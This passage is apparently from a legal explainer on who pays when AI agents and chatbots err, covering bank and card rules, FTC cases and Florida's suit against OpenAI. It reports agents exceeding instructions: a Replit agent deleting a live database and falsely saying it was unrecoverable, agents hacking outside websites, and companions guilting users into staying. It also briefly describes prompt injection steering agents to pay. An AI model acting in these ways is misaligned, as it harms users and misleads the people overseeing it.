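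The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes law reforms, has drafted model rules for consumers who use digital assistants. These rules also start by treating the assistant's acts as the consumer's own. In return, the consumer keeps normal consumer law protections and should have real control over the assistant, and the assistant's supplier should disclose conflicts of interest. Control matters most in a case like Ben's, because requiring the assistant to ask before spending 1,400 dollars would probably have prevented the loss.

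Ben's best chance of a full refund is a general US Department of Transportation rule on airline bookings. For tickets booked at least seven days before departure, airlines must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let passengers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. If Ben booked directly with an airline that allows cancellation and reads his confirmation email the same day, he can get all 1,400 dollars back. After 24 hours, many US airlines still give a travel credit for a non-refundable ticket, though often not for the cheapest fares.

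The EU's 14-day right to withdraw would let a consumer return a handbag that an agent had bought online. It does not cover hotel bookings for particular dates or ordinary passenger transport, so it would not help with Ben's ticket. Some sellers are trying to keep agents out. Amazon has blocked purchases through Meta's agent Muse, and United Airlines has announced that it will limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

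### When the chatbot belongs to the seller

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

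Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. He sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered him a 200-dollar coupon, which he turned down.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to think one part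 of a company's website is more accurate than another.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given Moffatt false information on which he reasonably relied. It awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 for the extra fare, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts do not have to follow its decisions. The case was also easy because Moffatt had a screenshot and the amount of his loss was clear.

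Ben's case is different because he chose the agent himself. Air Canada had to pay in *Moffatt* because it used the chatbot, and by the same reasoning Ben is responsible to the airline for the agent he used. *Moffatt* would help him more in a claim against the agent's provider, for instance if the provider's chatbot had told him the ticket was refundable.

In its 2026 guidance, the CMA also holds sellers responsible for their own AI agents, even if another company built them. It advises businesses to be open about their use of AI, set up agents to respect consumers' rights, monitor them and fix problems quickly. The guidance is mainly about agents that businesses use to deal with customers, so it does not settle who pays for a mistake by a shopper's own agent. But the provider of a shopping agent is also a business with customers, so it must not mislead them about what its agent will do.

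### Payments from a bank account

If Ben paid by debit card, the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect him against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives someone an "access device", such as a card or code, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this is true even if the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) expressly includes a username and password as an access device. *AI in banking*, an article by the banking software company Backbase, gives the example of someone who hands a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich, where the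 bank does not have to refund the money if the friend buys a Tesla instead.

An AI agent may not be such a "person", because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the agent was Ben's tool, so Ben made the payment himself, or that Ben gave his login to the agent's provider, which is an organisation. If the agent ran on Ben's own computer, the first argument would be stronger and the second weaker. Ben would have to argue that neither he nor anyone he had given access to made the payment. The bank has the better case when an agent just makes a mistake, but no court or regulator had decided the question by late November 2026, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on American banks.

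Ben has much more legal protection if a criminal steals his login from the agent's provider. Ben never gave the criminal access, so the criminal's transfers are unauthorised. Ben's maximum loss then depends on how quickly he reports the theft.

| When Ben tells the bank | The most he can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | 50 dollars |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfers | 500 dollars |
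| After those 60 days | The amount above, plus any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

Suppose the thief takes 200 dollars on Monday, Ben notices that day, and the thief takes another 900 dollars on Friday. If Ben reports the theft by Wednesday, he loses at most 50 dollars. If he waits until the following Monday, he can lose 500 dollars, and the bank bears the other 600. The bank cannot charge him more for being careless with his password.

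Prompt injection falls between a mistake and a theft. A criminal hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will follow them, for example by sending money. Ben could argue that the criminal really started the transfer, and that he never gave the criminal access. The bank would reply that Ben gave access to the agent that made the transfer. Regulation E does not clearly resolve this dispute, which matters a great deal for agents that read untrusted web pages.

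The Act makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. This helps a customer when nobody knows who made a payment, but it helps Ben less because his conversation with the agent would show that he had let it book travel.

### Payments by credit card

Under the federal Truth in Lending Act, a credit card holder owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorised use. But a use is authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority means that the cardholder made the person seem authorised. Ben may have given the agent apparent authority by saving his card in its account.

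Credit card holders can also dispute a "billing error", which includes a wrong amount and goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer must settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days, and cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Ben has no billing error to dispute, because the airline supplied the ticket that the agent ordered at the price it advertised. He would have a strong claim if the airline had charged $1,400 for a $140 ticket.

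Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. American Express is introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which covers transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. It is part of a wider system that checks whether a purchase matches what the user intended. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes two competing products, a credit card for agents from the trading app Robinhood and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card payments. Using such products could protect Ben better than handing an agent his login, because the card company knows from the start that an agent is paying.

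### European payment rules

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a card or login was lost or stolen, the customer may have to pay up to 50 euros of the loss, but customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence bear all of it. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone entered the correct password is not enough by itself.

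European banks must also usually check a customer's identity in two ways before an online payment, such as by a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. If Ben lived in the EU and approved the 1,400-euro payment in his banking app, his consent would be clear. If the agent had used his login and read the code itself, he could argue that he never agreed to the payment. The bank might then accuse him of gross negligence for giving the agent access to both.

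The EU has had a safer alternative to sharing passwords since 2018. Licensed firms can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and banks must give them access. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the licensed firm if that firm was at fault. A user whose agent paid through such a firm could claim from a solvent bank, but only if the payment counted as unauthorised.

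Another EU rule covers payments that a customer approved without knowing the exact amount, such as a hotel's charge for extras. If the seller started the payment and the amount was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to claim a refund. A user who told an agent to "book something cheap" might rely on this rule, but the agent would have confirmed an exact price at checkout, so the claim would succeed only if a court looked at the user's original instruction instead.

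British payment rules are similar, with a limit of 35 pounds instead of 50 euros. British credit card users also have a right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. If a seller breaks a contract or misdescribes something that costs more than 100 pounds and no more than 30,000, the card issuer is liable along with the seller. This right would not help with a ticket like Ben's, since the airline did nothing wrong.

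### The banks' new terms

In autumn 2026 several large American banks moved to keep outside agents out of customers' accounts. On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any agent into its systems. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it was blocking some services that use customers' logins to let agents move money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that both men warned that customers could be liable if an agent with their login did something they did not want. On 22 October Axios reported that major banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts and that some of these agents had apparently exceeded their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report.

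The banks then changed their contracts. According to Colliander, JPMorgan's terms of 27 October ban third parties from logging in with a customer's details and hold customers who allow it responsible for all losses. Citi went further in November, making customers responsible even if an AI tool leaks their login or a criminal hacks it. PNC also changed its terms, and Citizens sent its customers a similar message.

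Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that the bank may treat an outside agent's requests as the customer's own and may block some AI tools. The full terms are stricter. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a section under which the bank does not review an agent's transactions, even if someone has manipulated its inputs. Customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible for the agent until they notify the bank.

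These terms cannot override the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which does not let consumers waive the rights it gives them. Under Regulation E's commentary, an agreement cannot increase a consumer's liability beyond the legal limits. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge in their terms that the terms apply only as far as the law permits.

The new terms may change little for an ordinary mistake like the one in Ben's case. Wells Fargo's May agreement had a similar clause for human helpers, which made customers responsible even for transactions they "did not want or intend". If Regulation E's exception covers AI agents, Ben already bears the loss. If it does not, the bank cannot create such an exception by contract.

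Citi's clause on hacked tools is harder to defend. A customer has not given access to a thief who steals a login from an AI company, so the usual liability limits of 50 and 500 dollars should apply whatever Citi's terms say. Wells Fargo's demand for evidence that the customer switched the agent off is similarly weak, because under Regulation E a customer only has to tell the bank to end someone's authority. If the agent continued after that notice, its transfers would be unauthorised. But a customer who told only the agent to stop could still be liable for later transfers. Wells Fargo argues that it needs evidence because it cannot see customers withdraw permission outside its systems.

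Business accounts are outside Regulation E, so the new terms could apply in full to a sole trader who lets an agent pay invoices. The terms may also affect consumers who never go to court, because a customer who reads that they are liable may not ask for a refund.

Banks have good reasons to worry about software that logs in as a customer, but they also have a commercial interest, because agents that move savings to whichever bank pays the highest rate would make deposits more expensive for banks. Colliander notes that Citi's new terms do not apply to its own AI agents. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has argued that AI developers should pay for their agents' accidents. In December 2026 California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*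 (2026).

### Claiming from the agent's provider

If neither the airline nor the bank gives Ben his money back, he still has a claim against the provider that sold him the agent. The provider probably caused the loss, but Ben has to show that it broke a promise or a legal duty. If he told the agent "never buy without asking me" and the provider had advertised that the agent follows spending rules, he has good evidence of a breach. But if he only told it "get me to Denver next week", the provider can argue that the agent did what he asked.

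Ben must also take reasonable steps to reduce his loss. If the airline gives him a 1,000-dollar credit that he can realistically use, his claim falls to about 400 dollars. The provider's terms may limit damages to much less than that, often to roughly what he paid for the service. He cannot use product liability law to get around that limit, because his loss is purely economic.

Lost data raises similar problems. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the records himself.

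Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced technical changes, including automatic separation of test data from live data and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Lemkin had spent more than 600 dollars on extra usage within a few days, but a refund of his fees would have been poor compensation if the records had really been lost. He was also building a business application, so many consumer protections would not have applied to him.

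## What can the Federal Trade Commission do about AI services that deceive or manipulate users?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate an AI provider even if no customer has complained. Its main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Section 5 does not cover banks or airlines, so in Ben's case the FTC could pursue only the provider of his agent. One wrong ticket would not be enough for a case unless the provider had misled its customers or exposed many of them to the same loss.

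### The tests for deception and unfairness

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a firm's conduct was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the firm meant to mislead anyone. It also does not have to find a customer who believed the claim, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) acknowledges in comments to the agency. If a firm aims its advertising at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

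A firm also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. Suppose Ben's provider advertises that its agent always asks before buying, but has never tested this. The advertisement would be deceptive even if the agent usually did ask, because customers assume the firm has checked.

The Act's unfairness test, added in 1994, covers substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweigh any benefits. A substantial injury usually means lost money or harm to health, and a small loss counts if many people suffer it. Under a 1980 FTC policy statement, emotional distress alone is ordinarily not enough.

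Suppose a provider switches off its agent's purchase confirmations and mentions this only deep in the settings. If 100,000 users each lose $15 on unwanted orders, the total injury is $1.5 million. Users can't reasonably avoid a risk they don't know about. The provider would have to argue that faster checkout was worth more to its customers than the money they lost. That would be hard to argue if a confirmation takes two seconds.

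### What the FTC can obtain

A first breach of section 5 normally carries no penalty. Most FTC cases end in a consent order, in which a firm accepts restrictions, often for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. Once an order is final, each violation can cost the firm up to $53,088, according to the FTC. A firm that repeated a banned claim in 1,000 separate sales could in theory owe about $53 million.

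Refunds have become harder to get. For decades the FTC sued directly in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue a "permanent injunction", and asked the court to order repayment as well. By the agency's count, it returned $11.2 billion to nearly 10 million consumers over five years.

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) ended the FTC's practice of using injunctions to obtain refunds. Scott Tucker's companies had made payday loans on misleading terms. A customer who borrowed $300 and expected to repay $390 could end up paying $975. A lower court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that order because injunctions address future conduct rather than repayment for past conduct. It also noted that Congress had allowed refunds in another part of the FTC Act, under conditions the FTC was avoiding.

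Section 19 sets those conditions. Unless a firm broke a specific rule, the FTC must first win an administrative case, which it normally has to start within three years of the conduct. It must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This last condition is hard to meet for new AI designs, because a provider can reply that nobody had treated the design as fraud before.

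The FTC has much stronger remedies when a specific statute applies. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers automatically renewing subscriptions, allows both refunds and penalties. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. A companion provider that hid a renewal charge would also risk refunds and penalties under the Act. If a provider misled users about whether a companion could love them, the Act would apply only if the deception also affected how the provider signed them up or charged them.

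The FTC has also made firms delete AI models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Such an order stops a firm from benefiting from data it should not have used. The FTC could seek the same remedy against a provider that unlawfully trained a companion on children's conversations, but deletion would also take the companion away from every adult who relied on it. Courts have said little about the limits of this remedy because firms have generally accepted it in settlements.

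### Cases about false claims

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern false claims about what a product can do. DoNotPay, for example, charged subscribers 36 dollars every two months for what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. It ordered DoNotPay to pay 193,000 dollars, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop comparing the service to a human professional without evidence. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, dates the order to 14 January 2025.

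Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The final order of August 2025 required Workado to have evidence for future accuracy claims and to email its customers about the settlement, but it required no payment.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could hold phone conversations and replace human sales staff. The FTC alleged that the company deceived buyers about what the software could do, how much they would earn, and whether they could get refunds. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000, according to the agency. The FTC relied partly on its telemarketing and business opportunity rules, which allow it to ask a court for refunds despite *AMG Capital*.

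Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms claimed that their AI service, Active Listening, picked up conversations through phones and other smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) announced final orders on 27 August 2026 that require Cox to pay 880,000 dollars and the other two firms to pay 25,000 dollars each. The firms did not admit wrongdoing, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

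The money from Cox goes to the small businesses that bought the service, not to the people whose conversations it supposedly recorded. But the FTC also alleged that the firms had falsely claimed that those people had consented. In the agency's view, clicking through an app's mandatory terms is not consent to recording inside the home. That reasoning could matter to users of an AI companion with a microphone.

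False advertising cases are fairly easy to prove because the FTC can compare the advertisement with the product. The FTC used a broader theory against Rytr, a writing tool, arguing in 2024 that it helped people post fake reviews because it could generate customer reviews containing details the user had never supplied. The final order banned Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews but required no payment. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected to punishing a company for a tool merely because customers might misuse it.

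Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, an analysis by the law firm Parker Poe, describes the reversal as a rejection of cases based mainly on speculation about what users might do. It was also the first time the agency had expressly relied on the Trump administration's AI policies in such a decision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", as the law firm BCLP (2026) notes. A future case about a companion's design will therefore probably need evidence that the design has hurt people.

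### Inquiries into AI companions and agents

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they approve characters, what harms they look for before and after release, and how they enforce age limits. All three commissioners then in office voted for the inquiry.

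The FTC is using section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. It has apparently not published findings yet. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024. Meanwhile, Character Technologies has entered bankruptcy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

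Luka, the provider of Replika, was not among the seven, although three advocacy organisations had sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about it in January 2025. The complaint alleges that Luka used fake testimonials, manipulated users into buying upgrades and exploited their vulnerabilities, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Italy's data protection authority fined Luka 5 million euros four months later, but the FTC has apparently taken no public action.

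Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency does not have to answer it. Its investigations are usually confidential, so its silence does not show that it rejected the allegations. The testimonial claim is probably the easiest to pursue. An FTC rule has banned fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024, so if Luka used fake ones after that date, the agency could seek refunds and penalties without first winning an administrative case.

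The FTC came closer to suing a chatbot provider in January 2025, when it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Justice Department. It alleged that the chatbot posed risks to young users but did not publish the complaint. Ferguson opposed the referral, and the Justice Department does not appear to have filed a case.

A newer FTC investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency confirmed it on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices but has not said which conduct it is examining, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of reports by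 CBS and ABC. Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas by mid-October. Unlike the companion study, this investigation could lead directly to a case.

### Would a manipulative goodbye be unfair?

The best evidence of manipulation by companions comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). De Freitas and two colleagues had an AI model chat with companions on six popular apps as a user would and then say goodbye, collecting 200 farewells from each app, or 1,200 in total. They checked the companions' replies for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something by leaving, or writing as if the companion were physically holding the user back.

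On five of the apps, about 37% of the replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, used none. The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, some of whom chatted with a companion that used these tactics. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. But people usually write very little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple can mean only a few extra messages.

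Substantial injury would be the hardest part of an unfairness case to prove. A few extra minutes of chatting is a small loss, and the study did not measure whether users became ill, lonelier or poorer. The FTC would do better to look for lost money. If a companion had a million subscribers at $20 a month, and its guilt-inducing messages persuaded 2% of them to stay one month longer than they wanted, those subscribers would lose $400,000 in total. But the FTC would need the provider's data to prove such an effect, and participants in one of the experiments said the tactics made them more likely to abandon the app.

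The provider would argue that users can avoid any injury by closing the app. This argument is strong for most adults but weaker for a child or someone who has come to depend on the companion. The FTC's 1980 statement treats a practice as harder to avoid if it interferes with people's ability to make their own decisions. The provider chose to apply pressure just as users were leaving, which supports the argument that the injury was hard to avoid.

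The study is most useful for weighing harm against benefit. It found that people kept chatting out of anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, so the provider would struggle to show that the tactics benefited users. Flourish also shows that a companion can work without the tactics. If the FTC could prove an injury, it would probably win on this part of the test.

Two earlier settlements with Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, show what kind of injury might be enough. In 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds because confusing buttons had led players to make unwanted purchases. A separate complaint alleged that Epic had unfairly exposed some children to bullying and harassment by matching them with strangers and turning on live chat by default. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers. A case about a companion's effect on children could build on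 that second complaint, although Epic settled before a court ruled on it.

The FTC could also argue deception. In 2024 the anonymous messaging app NGL agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering its service to under-18s. NGL had allegedly sent users fake messages that appeared to come from real people, then charged them for hints about the sender. An AI companion's message begging a user not to leave is less clearly deceptive, because most users know they are talking to software. The argument would be stronger if the message led to a payment screen, or if the provider had advertised the companion as good for users' mental health.

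### The proposed policy on altered outputs

The FTC's newest theory concerns how a company designs its AI system. In July 2026 it published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* for public comment. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Both remaining commissioners voted to publish it.

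The FTC starts from the premise that AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can. A company that secretly trains a system to pursue some other goal may be deceiving them. Honest technical errors and blocking illegal content do not count as deception, though the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that a company could still break the law by understating how often its system makes mistakes. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other goal, but the disclosure must be clear and repeated, according to Reed Smith (2026). Inside Privacy adds that a company cannot bury it in the terms of service.

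The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The agency believes the threat of liability for discriminatory results could lead a company to suppress a correct answer to make outcomes more equal between groups. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, explains that under the proposal a company could not defend itself by saying that state law required the change. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Colorado had already repealed the Act and passed an amended version when the FTC published the proposal.

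Supporters of the proposal point out that people increasingly accept AI answers without checking them. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), comments from a foreign policy think tank, cites Pew Research Center surveys that found about half of American adults used chatbots. When Google showed an AI summary, users clicked on one of its sources only 1% of the time. FDD therefore considers hidden influences on AI answers a consumer protection problem. It wants the FTC to go further and make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments.

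Critics reply that no AI model has a neutral output that a company could leave unaltered. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, explain that an untuned language model only continues text in a statistically likely way, so developers have to make choices about its behaviour before it can answer questions usefully. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with about 20 other attorneys general, adds that correcting biased training data can make a system fairer without making it less accurate. For example, a hiring tool that rejects older applicants because of a pattern in old data is no more truthful than one that judges them on their skills.

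The digital rights groups also argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment. They compare it to a federal agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning about their bias. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview but advertises that it tells the truth. Under the proposal, the FTC might have to decide whether Catholic answers are accurate.

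The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can decide that a federal statute overrides a state one, and the FTC accepts that its Act does not expressly override state law. The attorneys general also object to the broad exemption for technical errors, because developers may eventually be able to prevent many of them but choose not to.

The neutrality objection is strong against a general duty to be accurate, but it does not protect a company that makes a specific promise and secretly designs its product to break it. Even the digital rights groups accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause commercial harm. A case about an AI companion could test the theory better than Colorado's law. If a provider advertises a companion that cares about its users' wellbeing but trains it mainly to keep them chatting, the hidden goal is commercial and users would probably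 want to know it. The FTC would not have to judge anyone's political or religious views, although the provider might still claim that the First Amendment protects its design choices.

The comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law, so adopting one would not create a new legal duty. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

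## What do state attorneys general and state chatbot laws add?

State law makes up for some of the FTC's weaknesses. Consumers can bring their own suits under state statutes, and an attorney general can usually seek penalties for a first violation. By mid-November 2026 at least ten states had sued OpenAI, and several had passed laws specifically about AI companions.

### How state statutes differ from the FTC Act

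If Ben proved that his agent's provider had deceived him, the amount he recovered would depend on where he lived. North Carolina courts must triple the damages whether or not the provider acted in bad faith, while Colorado courts triple them only if it did. Massachusetts courts award two to three times the loss if the provider acted knowingly. New York courts can increase an award only up to a total of $1,000, so Ben, who lost $1,400, would recover only his loss.

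The right to recover legal fees can matter more than the multiplier, because few lawyers would take a $1,400 case for a share of the winnings. Most state statutes let a consumer who wins recover legal fees from the provider. Florida lets whichever side wins recover them, so a consumer who loses may have to pay the provider's legal fees.

Civil penalties can be very large because they apply to each violation. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal. At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty represents at least 75,000 violations. A court could count violations by advertisement, by user or by conversation, and the choice can change the total a thousandfold.

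Some states also define unfairness more broadly than federal law does. Florida courts have called a practice unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". An attorney general could use this wording against a manipulative AI companion even if the injury was hard to measure. New York's main statute used to cover only deception, but since February 2026 its attorney general has also been able to pursue unfair and abusive practices.

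### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. He had opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts, four under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida alleges that OpenAI deceptively advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable enough to help run a 2,000-acre farm, while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous answers. The state also considers ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language deceptive because it suggests human qualities that the software lacks.

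The safety claim is easier to test because a court can compare OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" with the company's test results and incident records. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket is closer to ordinary sales talk. The argument about the word "I" is weaker still, since most adults know that ChatGPT is software.

Florida alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by releasing ChatGPT without adequate testing or age checks and by giving it features that encourage compulsive use. One such feature is memory, which OpenAI switched on by default and which the state says draws users in by simulating a personal connection. In a separate count, Florida alleges unconscionable practices, partly because users must accept OpenAI's terms or go without the service.

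The fourth count concerns the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent before a company knowingly collects personal data from children under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT and that OpenAI collects their data without this consent. Under Florida law, breaking another consumer protection law can be an unfair practice, so the state can seek its own penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

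The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida probably needs them because its unfair-practice statute excludes claims for personal injury or death. The complaint relies heavily on deaths, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It is unclear how far a state can recover damages for injuries to individual residents, who can bring their own claims.

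A public nuisance is something that harms the health or safety of a whole community, and a court can order whoever caused it to stop and to pay to fix it. States brought such claims against opioid companies with mixed results. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson, but the state's supreme court overturned the award in 2021 because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of products.

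Altman faces every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. To hold him liable under the unfair-practice statute, the state will have to show that he knew about the practices and either took part in them or had the power to control them.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the COPPA allegations raised a question of federal law. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reports that on 10 July Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court because it was suing only under state law. Judge Cannon agreed in September. According to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), she found that a state consumer claim based on a breach of federal law did not give her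 court jurisdiction. She also found that the case did not fall under complete preemption, a doctrine under which a few federal statutes turn any state claim in their field into a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides the fourth count.

### The request to stop model development

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continues. The main requests, listed in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT. The company would also have to get parental consent before collecting young children's data, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

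Much of the evidence for the first request concerns AI agents. The motion describes OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health site, and cites news reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Florida also uses OpenAI's warnings against it, arguing that the company has "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI had recently paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

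OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He said the company would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The court does not appear to have ruled on Florida's request by early December.

The request to stop model development goes well beyond ordinary consumer protection. The statute covers trade and commerce, and a model OpenAI is still training in California has no customers in Florida yet. The agents' break-ins were serious, but they did not mislead Floridians into buying anything, and Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm. The requests about advertising and children's data concern Florida consumers much more directly,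 so a judge could grant those and refuse the rest.

### The free-speech objection

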